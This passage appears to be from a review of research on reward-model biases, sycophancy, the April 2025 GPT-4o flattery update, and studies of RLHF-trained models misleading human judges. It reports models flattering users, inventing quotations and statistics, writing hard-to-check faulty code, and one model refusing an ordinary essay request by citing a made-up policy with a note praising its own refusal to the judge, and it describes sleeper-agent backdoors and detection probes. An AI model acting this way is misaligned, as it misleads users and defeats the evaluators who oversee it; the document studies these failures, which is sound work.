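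Fein and colleagues could remove much of this with a simple edit. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from unhedged ones, and subtracted it. The penalty for hedging almost disappeared, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed the same. They could not remove the tendency to favour agreement with the user this way, because it shares its direction with useful signals. Correcting the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8% when they used the reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to maths problems.

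Other measured biases involve very superficial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Correcting these biases one at a time may not help much because, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one redirects the optimisation towards others.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these biases to slight imbalances in the human labels. In a sample of the data behind four popular reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Under the usual formula for fitting reward models, this rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.18 points for jargon. But when two answers are otherwise equally good, even a bonus this small makes the one with jargon score higher every time. A slight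 preference in the human labels can thus produce a reward model that almost always favours the same feature, and best-of-n or reinforcement learning will then select for that feature.

### Choice blindness in raters

The human judgements used to train a reward model are less reliable than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a technique from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice to see whether they notice. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes had to justify their choice on the following page. On 200 occasions, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. In 91% of these cases, the participant did not object. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which confused the two, praised it as "specific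 and accurate."

The experiment establishes that many raters hold their preferences between unfamiliar answers too weakly to defend them, and that a written justification is poor evidence of why a rater chose as they did. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap and ordinary labelling involves no swaps. The 91% figure also counts as undetected anyone who noticed but said nothing, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, in several cases only in a questionnaire at the end. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

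Wu then tested the effect of unreliable labels by flipping some of them at random before training reward models. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop few developers would notice. The gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller of the two models tested, and when about 33% were wrong in the larger. As the real signal weakened, surface features had more influence on the scores. With 30% of labels flipped, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers did no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores still rose as more answers were sampled, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were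 steadily improving.

### Errors people catch and errors people share

Random noise in the labels makes a reward model worse, but misleading people takes an error that they share with it.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the gold-model design by using a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and training smaller language models to imitate its scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, every policy trained on them ended up with a high score from its own judge and a poor one from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Small judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and reasoned before scoring, seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' gold scores rose as well.

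Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 89.6% for creative writing on a popular benchmark where another language model, GPT-4.1, is the judge, putting it above Google's Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It made up the text of that policy, marked its response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. A person who had asked for the essay would see at once that the model hadn't written it.

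The fake note to the judge may be part of a fixed habit that more than 700 steps of training reinforced because it scored well. Liu and colleagues found the same routine in all 100 or so answers they inspected, whatever the request. The note is still the kind of manipulation that Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves to capture, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the policy was taking its evaluator into account.

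Finding out which of a reward model's errors people share requires testing both on the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time, collecting three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time. A policy that exploits those biases will annoy its readers, who will mark it down. For list formatting, the preferences differed only about 15% of the time, because people favoured lists nearly as strongly as the models did.

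Votes on real conversations are consistent with this mixed picture. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds that people tended to prefer answers with clearly separated sections in one large set of human preferences, and longer, more detailed answers in another. But *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs in which people voted against an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and at least as heavily formatted. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that people comparing two answers side by side tend to favour the more assertive one. If so, the reward models' penalty for hedging at least partly reflects human preferences.

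Lists can make a good answer easier to read, so a shared preference for them is not necessarily a shared error. They mislead only if they help a wrong answer pass as right, and comparing two versions of the same content cannot measure that. To test it, researchers need answers whose correctness they know and the raters don't.

Which remedies can work depends on whether raters share the reward model's error. If they would catch it, developers can show them the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on their verdicts. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the formula for reinforcement learning holds, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds β d log k to the final gold score. If raters share the error, each new round of comparisons reinforces it, and a larger or better-trained reward model reproduces it more faithfully. This problem cannot appear in the gold-model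 experiments, because they define the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission and give the robot hand as an example.

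## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People and reward models can both make the error of preferring answers that agree with the person asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. Anthropic's Claude 2 praised the reasoning in a paragraph about why the sun looks white from space when the user claimed to like it, but called the same paragraph flawed when the user claimed to dislike it. If a user added a wrong guess to a question, the chatbots' accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when the user admitted to being very unsure.

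In another test, the user answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then changed its answer 32% of the time, and Claude 1.3 86%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

### Agreement in the rating data

Developers had trained all five chatbots on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, funnier, or closer to the user's own beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

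Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would win at most about 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer that didn't.

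A second experiment tested whether a reward model would score agreement above truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, a model wrote thousands of persuasive paragraphs defending it, and a reward model picked the best. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these paragraphs above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it favored agreement, because the paragraphs were polished and the correction was a single short sentence. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time.

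Crowd workers, whom the researchers told not to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistaken claim, so the answers didn't flatter them. Their errors show that a well-written falsehood can persuade a neutral reader, but not how people would rate an answer that contradicts their own beliefs.

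### How much training adds

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. Two forms increased. The model more often biased its feedback toward the user's stated likes and dislikes, and it more often repeated users' mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. With an older reward model, biased feedback and the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer both increased, but repetition of mistakes showed no clear trend.

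By contrast, using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 answers (best-of-n sampling) reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy. The same reward model reduced sycophancy more when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the top of the conversation. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues claim only that a reward model strongly opposed to sycophancy would have trained it out.

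Later studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from, and some found it in models that had received no feedback training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and preference training to release. They also separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with, two things earlier studies had mixed together.

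If a pretrained model gives the right option a probability of 60% and a certain wrong option 20%, the right option leads by log(60/20), or 1.1. A user's suggestion that shifts the balance by 1.5 towards the wrong option will change the answer. After further training, the same model might give the two options 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. Even a suggestion with twice the influence, which shifts the balance by 3, would then leave the answer unchanged. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. A model can therefore look less sycophantic only because training has made it more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

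With this correction, two behaviours with different origins appeared. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the question, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Later training mostly preserved how models ranked sources, but often made the effects larger.

Models began giving in to objections after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where their confidence was lowest, and between 6% and 52% where it was highest. If the user named a different option, several released models switched almost regardless of their initial confidence. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would abandon its most confident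 answers less often.

This compliance was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training is not its only source. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning can come from assistants that learned from human feedback, so this stage may pass on their habits. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models that answered without reasoning first, so the percentages may not carry over to current assistants.

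### The condition for amplification

Preference training increases sycophancy in some cases and reduces it in others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact condition that determines which happens. They consider questions in which the user conveys a false belief, and sort answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

Their starting point is the earlier formula for the ideal trained policy, in which exp(reward / β) is each answer's multiplier and Z is the average multiplier over the starting policy's answers. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. The share of agreeing answers after training is the starting policy's average of A times the multiplier, divided by Z. Subtracting the original share gives

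change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(reward / β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than corrections. If a share p of the starting answers agree, this becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and M₀ is the average for corrections. When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the rewards, exp(reward / β) is close to 1 + reward / β, and the condition reduces to a difference in mean reward:

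change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always agrees with the false belief, so training has little to amplify.

Suppose a starting policy agrees with a user's misconception 20% of the time, and each agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.24 while each correction gets 0. Under the usual formula for fitting reward models, this gap corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the largest effect of a single feature in the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed. With β at 1, the approximation predicts that agreement will rise by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.24, or 3.8 percentage points, and the exact figure is 4.1. If the policy started at 1% agreement, the rise would be only 0.3 points.

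The average reward is a poor guide when optimisation is strong. Suppose instead that one correction in twenty is so clear that it gets a reward of 1, while the rest still get 0. The average reward for corrections is then 0.05, well below the 0.24 for agreement.

| β | Agreement if all corrections score 0 | Agreement if one correction in 20 scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 23% |
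| 0.25 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 73% | under 1% |

In the second case, weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic, but strong optimisation nearly eliminates sycophancy because the policy then mostly produces the few excellent corrections. Strong optimisation can instead increase sycophancy if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally high, even when corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. If the reward model can fit people's preferences perfectly, the difference in mean reward equals the average log-odds of a rater choosing an agreeing answer over a correction. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth loses 99% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward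 is about 0.09 lower. The tenth answer pulls the mean down because the reward model has to score it very low to fit its 99% loss rate.

Raters can have this bias without favouring either side of a debate, since they may prefer agreement with whatever the user believes. They might find agreement kinder, or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared misconceptions is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

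### Testing and correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The three reward models they compared, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

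The figure may partly reflect style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. An answer that supports the user may sound more confident, and reward models tend to penalise hedging. The figure also means that corrections scored at least as well on most questions, so a typical reward model does not always reward agreement.

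The researchers next split the questions by whether sycophantic answers had the higher mean reward, then applied best-of-n sampling. As n grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose in the group where they had scored higher and fell in the other, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly weak test, since best-of-n selects for high reward and the researchers had grouped the questions by reward. But they had measured the reward gap on a different model's answers, so it was at least not specific to one model's writing. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

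Their proposed remedy subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

penalty = β × log(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the first column of the table, the penalty is 0.24 at every β, exactly cancelling the advantage of agreement. In the second column it is 0.16 when β is 1 and zero at the two lower values. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

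They did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Applying the penalty requires an automatic way to detect when an answer endorses a belief the user only implied, and a way to determine that the belief is false. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would only return sycophancy to its starting level, which was well above zero in the models that Yao and colleagues studied.

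### What happened to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The release was complete by Friday. The new version flattered users, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes more serious problems, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

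In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." According to a longer account published on 2 May, the update had combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

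OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The condition that Shapira and colleagues derived shows how this could happen without any single signal being badly wrong. When optimisation is weak, the signals' reward gaps add up in proportion to their weights. For example, the primary signal might score agreement with a false belief 0.3 points below a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the combined gap is −0.14 and training reduces agreement. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the gap is +0.02 and training increases agreement.

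The numbers are invented, and the real explanation may be different. OpenAI knows what it changed, when it released the model, and what its tests found, but its account of the cause is an inference. It calls this account an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal in either of its statements, though that would have been the obvious way to check. The evidence on memory is weaker still, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

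### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the updated model did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no test in its release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

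The A/B tests were a particularly weak safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added as a reward signal in training. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their feedback makes the model more flattering and also improves its test results. This is Goodhart's law again, since the same measure was both the training target and the check on whether training had worked. The expert testers were using a different standard, which may be why they noticed something that didn't show up in the test results.

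OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This would help only if users come to see through flattery over time, because someone who never learns that the advice was bad may remain satisfied with it.

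### When users judge advice about themselves

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to flattery about their own behaviour. They first measured how common such flattery is by giving 11 widely used models 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts, and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. In one example, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, a Reddit user asked whether they were wrong to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

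The best-known result is that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The study uses this wording and press reports repeated it, but the figure almost certainly means percentage points. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time. That is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate, whereas a 48% increase would have brought the rate to only 58%.

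On the Reddit conflicts, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases and humans did so in 0%, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The human figure is zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged against the poster. The models endorsed harmful acts 47% of the time. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which is presumably where the 49 comes from.

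The study then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given support.

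Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive. Replies in a neutral tone influenced their judgement of the conflict as much as warm ones.

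The crowd workers in the 2023 experiment had no stake in the misconceptions they read about, and they usually preferred a good correction. The users in this experiment were judging advice about themselves, and they preferred the advice that left them with a worse understanding of their situation. If collected as thumbs-up feedback, their ratings would train a reward model to score flattery highly. The difference between the two groups fits the conjecture that bias is strongest when the person asking is also the judge, although Cheng and colleagues did not have outsiders rate the same replies for comparison.

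The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as supportive. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The distinction matters little for training, since a reward model learns only which answer people prefer. The study also measured whether people intended to return to the chatbot, not whether they did.

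### A cue in the prompt or a model of the person

The word "sycophancy" makes it easy to assume a motive, because it traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. The experiments measure only how answers change, and a change can have a much simpler cause.

Some flattery needs no information about the user. A model that always reassured people would endorse the person who left rubbish on a tree, along with everyone else who described their own behaviour. Its reassurance could even contradict what the user believes, as in Cheng and colleagues' example of a user who admits to having done something wrong and is told that they did what was right for them.

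To agree with users who hold opposite opinions, a model must at least respond to cues in their prompts, but the cue can be very simple. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", made the model more likely to choose it. Such a mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor recommending B. A good part of what looks like deference is therefore a tendency to repeat an option that appeared in the prompt.

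The unreliable stranger is a sharper test. If someone who is nearly always wrong says that the answer is B, a reader who believes that description should become less inclined to choose B. No model that Yao and colleagues tested did so at any stage of training. Some gave the claim slightly less weight than a bare mention of B, but it still pushed them towards B. A model reasoning about what the speaker knew should have moved the other way. The models seem instead to have combined two cues, the name of an option and a phrase about the speaker's reliability, and given more weight to the first.

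Giving in to objections looks similar. A rule of changing the answer whenever a user disagrees would explain why several models gave up the answers they were most sure of almost as readily as those they were least sure of, and why Claude 1.3 apologised on nearly every question. A system that predicted what each user would eventually think of its answer should change its answers more selectively, because a user who was only checking will be annoyed to get a wrong answer in place of a right one.

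None of this rules out a richer representation of the user in some models. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the internal activations from the fourteenth layer onwards. Similar flattery can therefore come from different internal processes, which the answers alone would not reveal. These processes could all still be responses to cues, so the result does not establish that any of them represents what the user believes.

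The mathematics of amplification does not settle the question either. Ordinary user feedback rewards a policy for detecting opinions and objections, and a learned response to those cues is enough to explain the sycophancy in these studies, probably including GPT-4o's. However, training on simulated users has produced much more extreme sycophancy.

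## Human judges before and after feedback training

If feedback training makes wrong answers look right, people should find a model harder to judge after the training than before it. Wen and colleagues tested this with paid judges and found a large effect. Their study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and others soon cited it as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how training can abruptly change a model's behaviour, treats it as a compelling example involving human feedback. A later re-examination of the code found that during training the model could not see most of the relevant text and the reward model could see none of it, so the judges' mistakes, though real, probably had a different cause.

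### Two tasks and three training rewards

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose correct answers are based on the votes of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

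Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task from 531 examples, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned the programming task from 2,148. Both then went through reinforcement learning with PPO, the same algorithm used for InstructGPT.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users give two models the same prompt and vote for the better answer.

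For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, while the judges' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 and with true correctness at 0.49.

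Wen and colleagues hired 45 judges for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, tested programs carelessly or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. This left 35 freelancers for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming. Reading judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programming judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They evaluated both versions on 250 questions in each set-up.

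### More approval without more correct answers

| Set-up | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The judges on the reading task were inaccurate even before feedback training, since they had three minutes to read a passage that takes about fifteen. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, these judges did worse than chance.

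These figures also show where the extra approval went. A wrong answer that a judge approves counts towards both the error rate and the approval rate, and the other kinds of answer cancel out once correctness is subtracted:

share of answers that are wrong and approved = (error rate + approval − correctness) / 2

With the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the new approval went to wrong answers. The same is true of programming if correctness stayed level. With the task-specific reward model, the share of answers that were correct and approved fell by about 5 points. This is odd, because a model that had only become better at arguing should have gained approval for its correct answers too. Some of the drop may be noise.

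The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each set-up. Comparing wrong answers to the same questions rules out the possibility that the rates rose only because training fixed the model's easy mistakes and left the subtle ones. Training multiplied the odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer by about 2.7 in both reading set-ups and by 2.2 in programming.

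Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible judges or a drop in effort could explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading set-ups and for 90% in programming, although the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Reading judges used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

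The judges were often confident in their mistakes. After the model's feedback training, judges on the reading task marked more wrong answers as certainly correct. Judges on the programming task more often chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

### Invented evidence and tangled programs

One reading question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after reinforcement learning, the model wrongly answered that this would bring publishers more money. Before, it gave a vague argument about publishing costs and subscriptions. Afterwards, it presented what looked like quotations, with named researchers and figures such as an extra $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The judge replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues describe the evidence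 as fabricated. Even if genuine, it would not have supported the answer, because it concerned national economies and not publishers' income.

The model invented evidence before reinforcement learning too, but judges often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. It also contradicted itself, in one case arguing at length for answer A before arguing for B. After training, it argued for only one side.

The programs changed in a similar way. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk with an empty till can give change to a queue of customers holding 25-, 50- and 100-rouble notes. The earlier model's program referred to the two previous customers without checking that there were any. Judges routinely look for this kind of error, and they caught it. The trained model's program was also wrong but didn't contain that error, so the judge wrote five tests, all of which the program passed.

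In another case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was so clear that the judge found the error just by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow, so the judge relied on testing it instead. It passed all the tests the judge ran. In general, the trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more separate paths through the code.

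Wen and colleagues trained the models again, this time rewarding true correctness, to see what a perfect reward would do. People then judged the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the earlier training. In the reading task, many judges now answered "unsure", because the reward depended only on which answer the model chose and did not improve its argument for that answer.

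### Intended sophistry and a probe that failed

In most earlier research on misleading models, researchers produced the behaviour on purpose, through the reward, the example data or the prompt. Wen and colleagues call this *intended sophistry*. One example is the "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers test detection methods on such models, hoping the methods will also work on models that became misleading by accident.

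Wen and colleagues tested that hope with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Anthropic researchers had built one from a single pair of exchanges in which a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction while the model writes a program. On the sleeper agent, this probe had scored 99.3%, which is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%.

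Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations and searching over layers and settings. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own feedback-trained model. They concluded that success against intended sophistry does not reliably predict success against unintended sophistry.

The probe may also have failed because the model doesn't represent its errors. A probe can find only a difference that exists inside the network. A sleeper agent has learned when to write bad code, so its activations probably differ when it does. A model that has merely learned a persuasive style might produce wrong answers the same way it produces right ones, without representing the error anywhere. The failure fits the selection explanation, but the probe could also have failed by looking for the wrong signal in a model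 that did represent its errors.

### What the training left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the study's code for the reading task with the general reward model. Much as in the original study, the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy fell. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues released from before reinforcement learning already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

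A possible reason is that the code kept at most 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened story didn't contain enough information to determine the answer for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. These are one model's estimates, but they are probably about right, because GPT-4o picked the correct answer from the full story more than 90% of the time.

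The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story, so neither could check whether a quotation was real.

On questions with two options, the policy's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, so it was guessing. Training could not teach it the contents of a story it had not seen, so it could raise its reward only by arguing better. Under the earlier formula for the ideal trained policy, if a convincing argument earns β more reward than a weak one, training multiplies its odds relative to the weak one by about 2.7, whichever answer it supports. The change in the judges' verdicts was about this large, although nobody measured the actual reward gap.

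The reward model could not see the story, so it was in much the same position as the people who watched the robot hand on video. The human judges could consult the story, though they could not read all of it in three minutes, and the arguments the policy had learned to use on the reward model still misled them.

### Rerunning the experiment with the full story

Chandna and colleagues next ran the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original model answered first and then justified its choice. They modeled their new prompts on those in an earlier study of AI debate. The prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and instruct the reward model not to trust quotations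 that don't.

Accuracy now rose along with the reward model's score. In the critique's appendix, it rises from 36% to 70% during training, while a footnote gives 49% before reinforcement learning and 72% after. The 36% figure is well below chance, perhaps because some answers were cut off before the model had made its choice, a problem the appendix reports occurring early in training.

Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's story and removed the reward model's copy again.

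| | Story cut for the policy and missing for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Score rises, accuracy slips to about 50% | Not possible, as most stories are too long for Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near guessing, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises to about 70% |

In the bottom row, access to the story accounts for the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking had already disappeared in the bottom-left cell, where the story was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed it. The critique's summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than its ablation supports.

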